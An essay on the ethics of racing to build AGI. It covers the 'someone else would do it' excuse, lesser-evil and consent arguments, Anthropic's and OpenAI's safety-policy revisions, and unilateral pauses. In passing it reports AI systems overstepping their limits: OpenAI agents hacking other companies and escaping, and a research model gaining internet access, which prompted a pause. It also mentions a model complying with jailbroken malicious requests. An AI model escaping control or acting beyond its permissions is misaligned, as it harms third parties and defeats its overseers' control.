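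Rotblat's reason for staying depended on a German bomb, so it came with a clear test. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so. He doesn't say how anyone would recognise that time, and one of his readers asked him about this. Without such a test, "someone else would do it" can justify staying indefinitely.

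### When everyone points to everyone else

Suppose three companies are building AGI, and each would stop if the other two did. If they cause a catastrophe, the moral premise seems to excuse all three, because none could have prevented it by withdrawing alone, even though they could have prevented it together. Parfit accepts something close to this in his draft. He holds that a group can act wrongly while each member acts rightly, because the group had an option that no member had alone, but that only individuals can deserve blame. Many people would consider it reason enough to reject the moral premise that no one is at fault for a disaster all three companies caused.

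A consequentialist can reply that besides building or abstaining, the companies can offer to stop together, invite inspectors and ask governments for binding rules. A company that could have done these things but didn't has made a difference, and can deserve blame for it.

The excuse is also circular in this example. Companies A and B each build because the other will, so each relies on the other using the same excuse. Rotblat's original reason wasn't circular, because he believed Hitler would want the bomb whatever the Allies did.

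Carlsmith argues that the AI race isn't fully circular either. Some current and potential developers talk as if they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so a company can't expect them to match its restraint. This is a good reply if those developers could finish just as soon without the leaders' work, but many followers partly depend on what the leaders publish and release.

A developer whose only justification for building AGI is that others will build it anyway should want those others to stop. Anthropic's support for a joint pause is consistent with this, although Amodei's case for building AI also rests on its benefits. A company that says it builds AGI only because others will, while lobbying against rules that would stop them all, is helping to preserve the situation it uses as an excuse.

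## May a developer put everyone at risk to forestall a worse one?

A developer that expects to lower the total risk can argue that the danger it creates is the lesser of two evils, which is a better defence than "someone else would do it anyway". Lawyers and philosophers accept the lesser-evil defence in some emergencies, under certain conditions, and racing to build AGI meets some of those conditions better than others.

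### The lesser-evil defence

Imagine a river is about to flood a town. An engineer opens a sluice and sends the water into a valley, where it destroys a farm and may drown the family who live there. Most people would think she acted rightly if the town really would have flooded and opening the sluice saved it (necessity), and if the harm she prevented was much greater than the harm she caused (proportion). They would also expect that no other way of saving the town would have done less harm, and that she had not caused the emergency herself by neglecting the dam.

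A company can easily show that other companies are trying to build AGI. To meet the necessity condition, it must also show that finishing first would prevent the harm. That is harder, because a careless competitor could finish a few months later with an equally dangerous system.

Whether the risk is proportionate depends on how one weighs harm caused against harm prevented. In the earlier example of a cautious team half as dangerous as its competitors, the team's entry removed 12 percentage points of risk and added 6 points of its own. Someone who cares only about total risk would approve. Many philosophers would require more than a net reduction, because they think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. If the harm prevented had to be five times the harm caused, the team could be at most a fifth as dangerous as the developers it displaced.

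The cautious team has a good reply. The engineer harms one family to save other people, but in the AI example the people put at risk are also the people protected. The team's entry lowers everyone's own risk from 30 to 24 per cent, so it is more like an operation that improves a patient's chances. This makes a strict ratio harder to defend, although a surgeon needs the patient's consent before operating.

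Whether there is a better option is much disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer of a slowdown is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate one. Lifland would resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then only as slowly as possible without losing the race. If Lifland is right that this could work, racing before anyone has tried it fails the condition. A single company can't negotiate with China, but it can ask its government to and avoid lobbying against an agreement.

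The developers do worst on the last condition. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, lets people break the law to prevent a greater harm, but limits that defence if they caused the emergency through recklessness or negligence. Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field counts against the developers, as does the rush that followed ChatGPT.

But an engineer who had neglected the dam should still open the sluice. Her neglect affects what she owes afterwards, starting with the price of the farm. A developer could not pay such a debt. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, cites Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for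 the whole insurance industry to cover.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026) reproduces his posts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. The objection is partly that employees and shareholders accept the danger in return for a chance of great wealth, while a farmer in rural Bolivia faces the same risk of death, may gain little, and has never been asked whether to accept it.

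The risk is also far larger than regulators usually let an industry impose. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the limit for a member of the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. A 10 per cent risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times that limit.

Philosophers disagree about what makes it acceptable to impose a risk on others. On the simplest view, a risk is acceptable if its total expected benefits outweigh its total expected harms, and consent doesn't matter in itself. This view is easy to apply, but it would allow a company to endanger a village for the convenience of a large enough city.

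A view based on rights protects the villagers, but it is hard to say how far the protection goes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car, but if only large chances count, any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

Contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon ask whether each person could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. Some of them judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. On this version, a cautious team could justify its entry into the race even to the Bolivian farmer, provided that its entry lowered the farmer's risk. The whole industry's decision to build AGI would be much harder to justify, because the farmer would be safer if nobody built it.

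The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows exceptions. His *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because the people it endangers also get to travel and receive goods that others deliver. AI development could pass it too if there were a reliable way to share the gains and the people at risk had some control over the rules. At present, the farmer has only the companies' promise that the benefits will arrive.

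#### The risks of doing nothing

Defenders of racing reply that inaction also imposes risks. If the cautious team stays out, the public faces the careless developer's 30 per cent risk, and nobody agreed to that either. People also go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. If every person could veto every risk, no developer could build AGI, but no government could stop a developer from building it either, because somebody would object to losing a possible cure.

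This reply works against a demand for everyone's actual consent, which no policy on AI could satisfy. It works less well as a defence of acting without asking at all. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree, but only because the patient can't answer and the operation can't wait. The public can answer, and companies have been developing AGI for over a decade, which was long enough for legislatures to debate it. So the realistic demand is for a fair public decision. A developer that helps to shorten the time for that decision has a weaker claim that there was no time to ask.

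### What delay costs

The case for haste depends on how much good AI would do. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

To see how much risk would justify a delay, take assumptions that favour haste. If AGI goes well, it ends death from disease and ageing at once and gives everyone a very long life. If it goes badly, it kills everyone. Let *p* be the chance that it goes badly if developers finish it now, *m* a person's chance of dying in the coming year, and *Δ* the amount by which a year's delay would lower *p*. Without the delay, the person gets the long life with probability 1 − *p*. With it, the probability is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *Δ*). So the delay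 helps this person if

*Δ* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*).

The table gives the results when *p* is 20 per cent.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Young adult in a rich country | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| World average | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| Someone in their late eighties | 10% | 8.9 points |

If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, waiting that long is in nearly everyone's interest, even on these assumptions. Each further year of safety research would lower the risk by less, and at some point a very old or ill person would rationally want to go ahead while a healthy twenty-year-old would still want to wait. No single policy suits both, which is another reason a developer can't assume the public would agree with it.

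The calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and someone who gives those future lives equal weight should accept a far longer delay. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He added that speed matters much more if only existing people count, because they will die while they wait.

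Many philosophers reject both extremes. They doubt that failing to create possible people wrongs them, but still think the end of humanity would be worse than just the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Someone with this intermediate view would wait longer than the table suggests, but not for millions of years. The disagreement matters less than it seems while a year of delay still lowers the risk by several percentage points, but it matters a great deal to a decision about whether to stop for decades.

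### Must democracies lead?

Some people accept all these dangers and still think democracies have to stay ahead, because they fear what an authoritarian government would do with AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument about the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. AI could do much of that work. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had early access to a powerful hacking tool.

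Amodei's September essay adds a military argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided losing control, he says, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. According to Bauschard, Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

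Evidence on safety practices gives this argument some support. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, while the American models complied with 8 per cent.

In *2028*, however, Anthropic wants democracies to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months mainly through stricter chip controls and action against distillation, rather than by developing AI faster. It also warns that in a close race, companies would test their models less and governments would hesitate to regulate them. A lead won by holding China back could give American developers more time for safety. But Anthropic put the current American lead at only several months, so until the gap grew, Amodei's rule would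 allow only a short slowdown.

The argument also requires comparing how bad the two disasters would be. If domination by a dictatorship were half as bad as extinction, a policy that raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have to cut the risk of domination by more than two percentage points to do more good than harm. People can reasonably disagree about how the two compare. Dictatorships have usually ended eventually, though one that controlled AGI might not.

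#### The case against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI*. They grant that AGI may arrive soon and may let the winner dominate everyone else. They mainly discuss whether racing serves a nation's own interest, and hold that the same arguments undermine the moral case for racing.

They mainly argue that winning the race would remove only some of the dangers. A state with an obedient AGI could still misuse it, or provoke a preventive attack from a rival that expects to be dominated. Preventing either takes laws and treaties, which better AI research can't produce on schedule. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a developer gains little by learning that a system is dangerous if stopping would mean losing the race. Winning may also bring less advantage than it seems to offer. A rival could steal the leader's weights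 or sabotage its data centres, and a narrow lead might not bring military dominance.

The paper expresses these points by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one side's payoffs, with the original numbers in brackets.

| | Opponent restrains itself | Opponent races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

These changes alone don't make restraint the better choice. Racing is now only as good as restraint if the opponent holds back, but it is still better if the opponent races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its opponent would race. The case against racing has to rest on the paper's further claims that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

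If restraint made the opponent 80 per cent likely to hold back and racing made it only 40 per cent likely, restraint would be worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. If restraint raised the chance only to 60 per cent, the two would be equal. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, but they show how much the better choice depends on influence over the opponent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

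In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose a race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is, and the United States has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China. They suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat, as earlier lobbies exaggerated foreign dangers when they had something to gain.

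This is a useful warning after the missile gap, but public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme. Whatever the Chinese government intends now, its companies are only months behind the frontier, so it could change its mind and catch up quickly. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks China could see an overwhelming American lead as its last chance to act.

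The paper's remedies are its weakest part. Rendall and colleagues admit that better algorithms would eventually defeat limits on AI development, and that an international agency would face the same obstacles that long hindered control of atomic energy. They have more hope for sharing alignment research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it would make either side less likely to lose control of AGI, but would do nothing about a dictatorship whose AGI worked as intended, which is one of Anthropic's main fears.

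Bauschard points out that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, but assumes when he discusses China that it will obey whoever builds it. The more likely it is that nobody can control AGI, the less it matters which country builds it first. The argument for democratic leadership is therefore strongest for systems that people can control, and it supports keeping chips from China more strongly than it supports building faster at home.

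### Who may decide?

In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to stay alive. They pleaded necessity, and the court convicted them of murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He objected that the sailors' defence would let the people who benefited from a killing decide whether it was necessary.

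In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf makes a similar objection to AI companies. He accepts that Amodei is worried, but points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This gives others a reason to discount Amodei's judgment that Anthropic should keep building, since he would lose a great deal by concluding otherwise, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the risks.

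Outside evaluators are meant to correct for this bias, but Karpf doubts that they can if a company admits them voluntarily. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. Amodei's November proposal would answer part of this criticism by making such evaluators compulsory.

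Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have gone to court instead of waiting for legislation. On 12 November 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development.

The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent such harm.

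These quotations are good evidence that the companies knew they were imposing a grave risk. They are poor evidence that any one company increased it, because someone who puts the danger at 25 per cent may believe it would be 35 per cent without their company. The lesser-evil defence depends on how the risk with the company compares with the risk without it. The objection from consent applies either way, because people have a claim to be asked about a 25 per cent risk even if the alternative is worse.

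A court order against five American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and a judge in San Francisco is badly placed to weigh that. Still, a judge has no shares in the companies and must give reasons in public. A legislature would be better placed than a judge to decide, because it can set rules for the whole industry and voters can remove its members. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slower development would leave more time for public debate.

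No national legislature can consent on behalf of most of the people at risk. Even a unanimous US Congress would represent only about 4 per cent of the world's population. An international agreement would represent more people, but it would also give authoritarian governments a say in the decision, including China's, which Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead of.

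## What should a developer do while its competitors continue?

A developer already at the frontier can carry on, match its competitors' safety measures, promise restraint if others do the same, pause alone for a limited time, or stop for good. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in 2026 it made most of that promise depend on what competitors do.

### From a promise to pause to version 3

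Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need matching safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training more capable models or hold back their release until they were. Anthropic described the safeguards for near-term models in detail but left those for much stronger models largely undefined.

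Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it had rewritten the policy. The old version had pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and competitors had adopted similar policies. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

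Anthropic also concluded that American politics was hostile to regulation and that some of the planned safeguards were too hard for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

In 2023, the answer for a company without the safeguards would have been to pause training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective-action problem that counts against pausing. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while careless competitors continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the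 recommendations unilaterally.

This applies the argument from inevitability to staying in the race rather than entering it. It has the same weaknesses, because followers learn from the leaders and a developer's presence can make the others move faster. Anthropic also gave up the promise before a competitor's behaviour had forced it to choose, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

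### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row.

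| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
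| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific |

The omitted case looks the most likely. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second row requires every competitor near the threshold to have strong safety measures, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from that commitment. A careful competitor that kept its precautions secret would also release it, because Anthropic would lack evidence of them. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

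In the omitted case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it thinks the industry's risk is high but continues partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, it commits to publishing a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the independent trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use the excuse that someone else would do it, but it can follow all of them and still go ahead.

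#### Did Anthropic drop its one binding promise?

Critics say Anthropic dropped its promise to wait where it mattered most. A developer has the most to lose by waiting when it is in a close race with careless competitors, and that is the one situation in which Anthropic no longer promises to wait. It replaced the promise mainly with public goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic also says the old requirements forced it to build safeguards faster, so weaker requirements may put less pressure on it to do so.

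The old promise was always conditional, though. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could also amend the policy whenever its board agreed. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard, reasoning that the dangers in question didn't depend on a few employees stealing a model.

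The critics' better point is that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the default from waiting to continuing. The 2024 version required Anthropic to wait unless a competitor's behaviour gave it a reason not to. Version 3 requires a delay only if there is good evidence that competitors are safe or far behind, and such evidence is usually missing.

Anthropic can reply that a promise it expected to break would have protected nobody. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would pass, but that this would have been worse. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty but a weaker one of its decision, because the company could also have kept the promise to pause and added a time limit.

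### Matching a careless competitor

OpenAI adopted a similar condition earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company may reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

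The last requirement prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but still lets it lower its safeguards almost to that company's level. If every developer kept its safeguards just above those of the most careless one, that company would in effect set the standard for all of them. The test of overall risk has a similar flaw, because each of five developers could truthfully find that its own adjustment added little risk, even if the five adjustments together added a lot.

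OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may not last. By November it had introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe. A strict requirement for safety cases would leave little room for the clause, because a competitor's carelessness is not evidence that OpenAI's own system is safe.

Matching competitors' safeguards works better when theirs are stronger than the developer's own. A developer loses little by copying a better safeguard that costs about the same as its current one, which is why Anthropic can promise to try to do so whatever else happens.

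### Keep the lead or pause now?

In autumn 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which criticizes a view he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that companies that take the alignment problem seriously must stop, and that their like-minded employees must quit, even if the race will go on without them. Under this view, countries would have the same duty.

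Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C, under which the careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become superintelligent and truly dangerous, they pause together, or alone if only one is left, and put all their effort into making a single system safe. They release it just before a careless competitor catches up. Alexander argues that stopping now would leave the careful companies unable to carry out Plan C if Plan A fails.

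Nicholas Decker makes a similar argument from economics. Safety measures cost money and time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, writes. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.)

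#### The moral objection to Plan C

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that anybody could adopt Plan C. Under the plan, the good side builds the dangerous technology first, and every side thinks it is the good one. He sees little practical difference between this and openly nationalist calls for America to dominate AI. Using an idea from Alexander's earlier essays, he asks for methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is one such method, because true claims are easier to support, but a faster training run helps whoever has it.

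*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander too favours bargains from which everyone gains. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. So the two men agree about what to try first, but disagree about what a developer may do if bargaining fails. This disagreement matters now because a company has to start building its lead long before anyone knows whether the bargaining has failed.

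#### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier company announce that it has stopped capability research. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or its small capability experiments as well. Its staff would keep their jobs and move to alignment and to improving existing products. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

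The company would define the pause itself, in terms of its existing teams and projects. That is much easier than agreeing with competitors on what counts as capability research. It could then work with other companies and countries to develop its definition into a shared one.

Alexander assumed that getting a company to promise a pause if others pause is easier than getting it to pause alone. Irving disagrees, arguing that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's appendix supports his argument, since it makes the company's duties depend on evidence that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

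Irving's plan has a milder form of the same problem. The company would have to judge whether others had really followed, and a competitor might announce a pause that changed little. Competitors could also wait for the pause to end, and one that prefers to race whatever others do would lose nothing by waiting. But in an assurance game, a pause that visibly sets the company back could create the missing trust.

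### How likely must others be to follow?

A rough calculation shows how the options compare. Suppose again that a careful developer's system would carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and its competitors' systems 30 per cent, and that the careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first. If it carries on, the total risk is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30, or 24 per cent. If a limited pause that nobody joins cuts its chance of finishing first to 30 per cent, the total risk rises to 25.5 per cent. If it stops for good and nobody follows, the risk is 30 per cent. Suppose also that if the others do follow, the total risk halves from 24 to 12 per cent.

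Let *p* be the probability that the others follow, *G* the reduction in risk if they do, and *L* the increase if they don't. Pausing lowers the expected risk if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

For the limited pause, *L* is 1.5 points and *G* is 12, so the threshold is 1.5/13.5, or 11 per cent.

| Developer's risk compared with its competitors' | Limited pause | Stopping for good |
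|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 11% | 33% |
| Nine-tenths as large | 2% | 8% |

A limited pause requires much less confidence in competitors than a permanent exit does, because less is lost if it fails. A developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors has little to lose by pausing, because it matters less who wins. So a company that doubts that it is more careful than its competitors has a stronger reason to try a pause.

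A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that it would be unwise for Anthropic to stop alone if AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. Those figures put Anthropic's risk at half its competitors' (20 per cent against 40), as in the first row. They are a reason not to stop for good, unless others are fairly likely to follow, but a much weaker reason not to take a limited pause, which the commenter didn't consider separately.

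The table leaves out some effects. A company's exit might slow its competitors, which would make stopping look better. A failed pause might discourage others from trying one. Stopping for good might persuade more people than a pause that everyone expects to end, so *p* might differ between the columns.

### What the two sides disagree about

Most of the dispute is about facts, such as how large a lead the careful companies will have when they need it. Alexander's plan requires them to keep their lead and use it late. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following much the same plan and predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. A lead over Chinese developers could be longer, but it helps only if the American companies pause together.

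They also disagree about how much safety research is needed. If a few months of work on a nearly finished system would be enough, saving the lead makes sense, because researchers learn most from the strongest models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping. If so, no company's lead is long enough, and a pause is valuable mainly because it might help bring about an international agreement.

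A developer that saves its lead so that it can stop later must also recognise when to stop. Stopping too early uses up the lead on weaker models, but stopping too late may be fatal. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed thresholds it had defined itself, so it may not recognise when to stop either. Decker thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If that is right, stopping now would be early, but three more years of racing would also give competitors a long time to catch up.

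The effect on politics is just as uncertain. Alexander thinks SURA would hurt even the chances of a worldwide pause. Mowshowitz accepts that Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare in case a global pause fails, and that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C. But he expects reasonable versions to help both plans, because a few companies or employees stopping is very different from all the careful ones disappearing at once.

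Some opponents of stopping fear that society would never start again. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this hard to believe, because people are unlikely to forget a technology they think is so valuable. Her point holds for society but not for a single company, which can't easily reopen after closing because its researchers will have taken other jobs, some with its competitors. Irving's plan avoids that loss by keeping the staff together.

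On this evidence, a limited pause looks better than stopping permanently or making a conditional promise whose conditions nobody can check. Whether it looks better than continuing depends mostly on *p*, which nobody has measured.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Employees face a similar choice about whether to stay. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the month before. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

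Bengio's advice is strongest for people who make models more capable, because their departure slows the company at least slightly and removes little safety work. A safety researcher's departure may draw attention to the danger and deprive the company of a respectable name, but it also removes someone who might have found a flaw or objected to a reckless release. If everyone who takes the danger seriously leaves, only people who don't will remain to decide whether to pause. Alexander objects to SURA partly because it tells alignment researchers to quit on the same terms as everyone else.

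Resignations seem to attract attention. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported a surge of public interest in AI risk after Coxon left. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in the same month, and the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies was only weeks old, so it is hard to say how much of the surge Coxon's resignation caused. Later resignations will probably attract less attention than the first, unless many people leave together or reveal something new.

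Like Rotblat, an employee who stays can have a condition for leaving. An AI researcher might decide to leave if the company refused to join a pause that its main competitors had accepted, or released a model that its own safety team thought dangerous. Staff could make such conditions more effective by agreeing on them together, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than fifty.

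### What short stops have cost

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When training resumed, its frontier runs no longer had live internet access.

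The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. So stopping for a few weeks did not push OpenAI out of the leading group. Even if each day of pausing had delayed its models by a full day, the delay would have been about a quarter of the three months by which the best open-weight model trailed in December. The actual delay is unknown, because nobody outside the company can say when OpenAI would have released the model otherwise, and much of its research may have continued during the pauses.

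These pauses don't test what happens when a developer stops in order to get others to stop. OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of some of its own systems, which would have been a good reason to stop even without any competitors. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, reports that OpenAI's agents had begun escaping in May, months before the first pause. Competitors had no reason to see a pause to fix this as an offer to stop together, and both pauses were over within two weeks. If no competitor stopped in response, that is almost no evidence about *p*.

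Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym reprints, Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment before starting the run. None of the situations in the policy's appendix required the delay, so it is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back without a binding promise. One commenter wondered whether it was a real sacrifice, since the company might have just finished other training runs and planned to spend the time refining those models anyway. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose a sham.

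Anthropic delayed one large training run by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Anthropic let its research continue, and a run that starts later can use whatever the researchers have discovered in the meantime. By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capability research would have a larger effect. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

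Irving's proposal leaves open whether a pause should cover small experiments as well as frontier training runs. Pausing only the large runs would require little sacrifice from a developer, but it would gain little time and give competitors little proof of sincerity. A better test would pause capability experiments too and let outside evaluators confirm that they had stopped. The developer would say in advance how long it would wait and what its competitors would have to do for the pause to continue. The pause would probably need to last for months, because 11 days is too short for a competitor to change its plans and let others verify the change.
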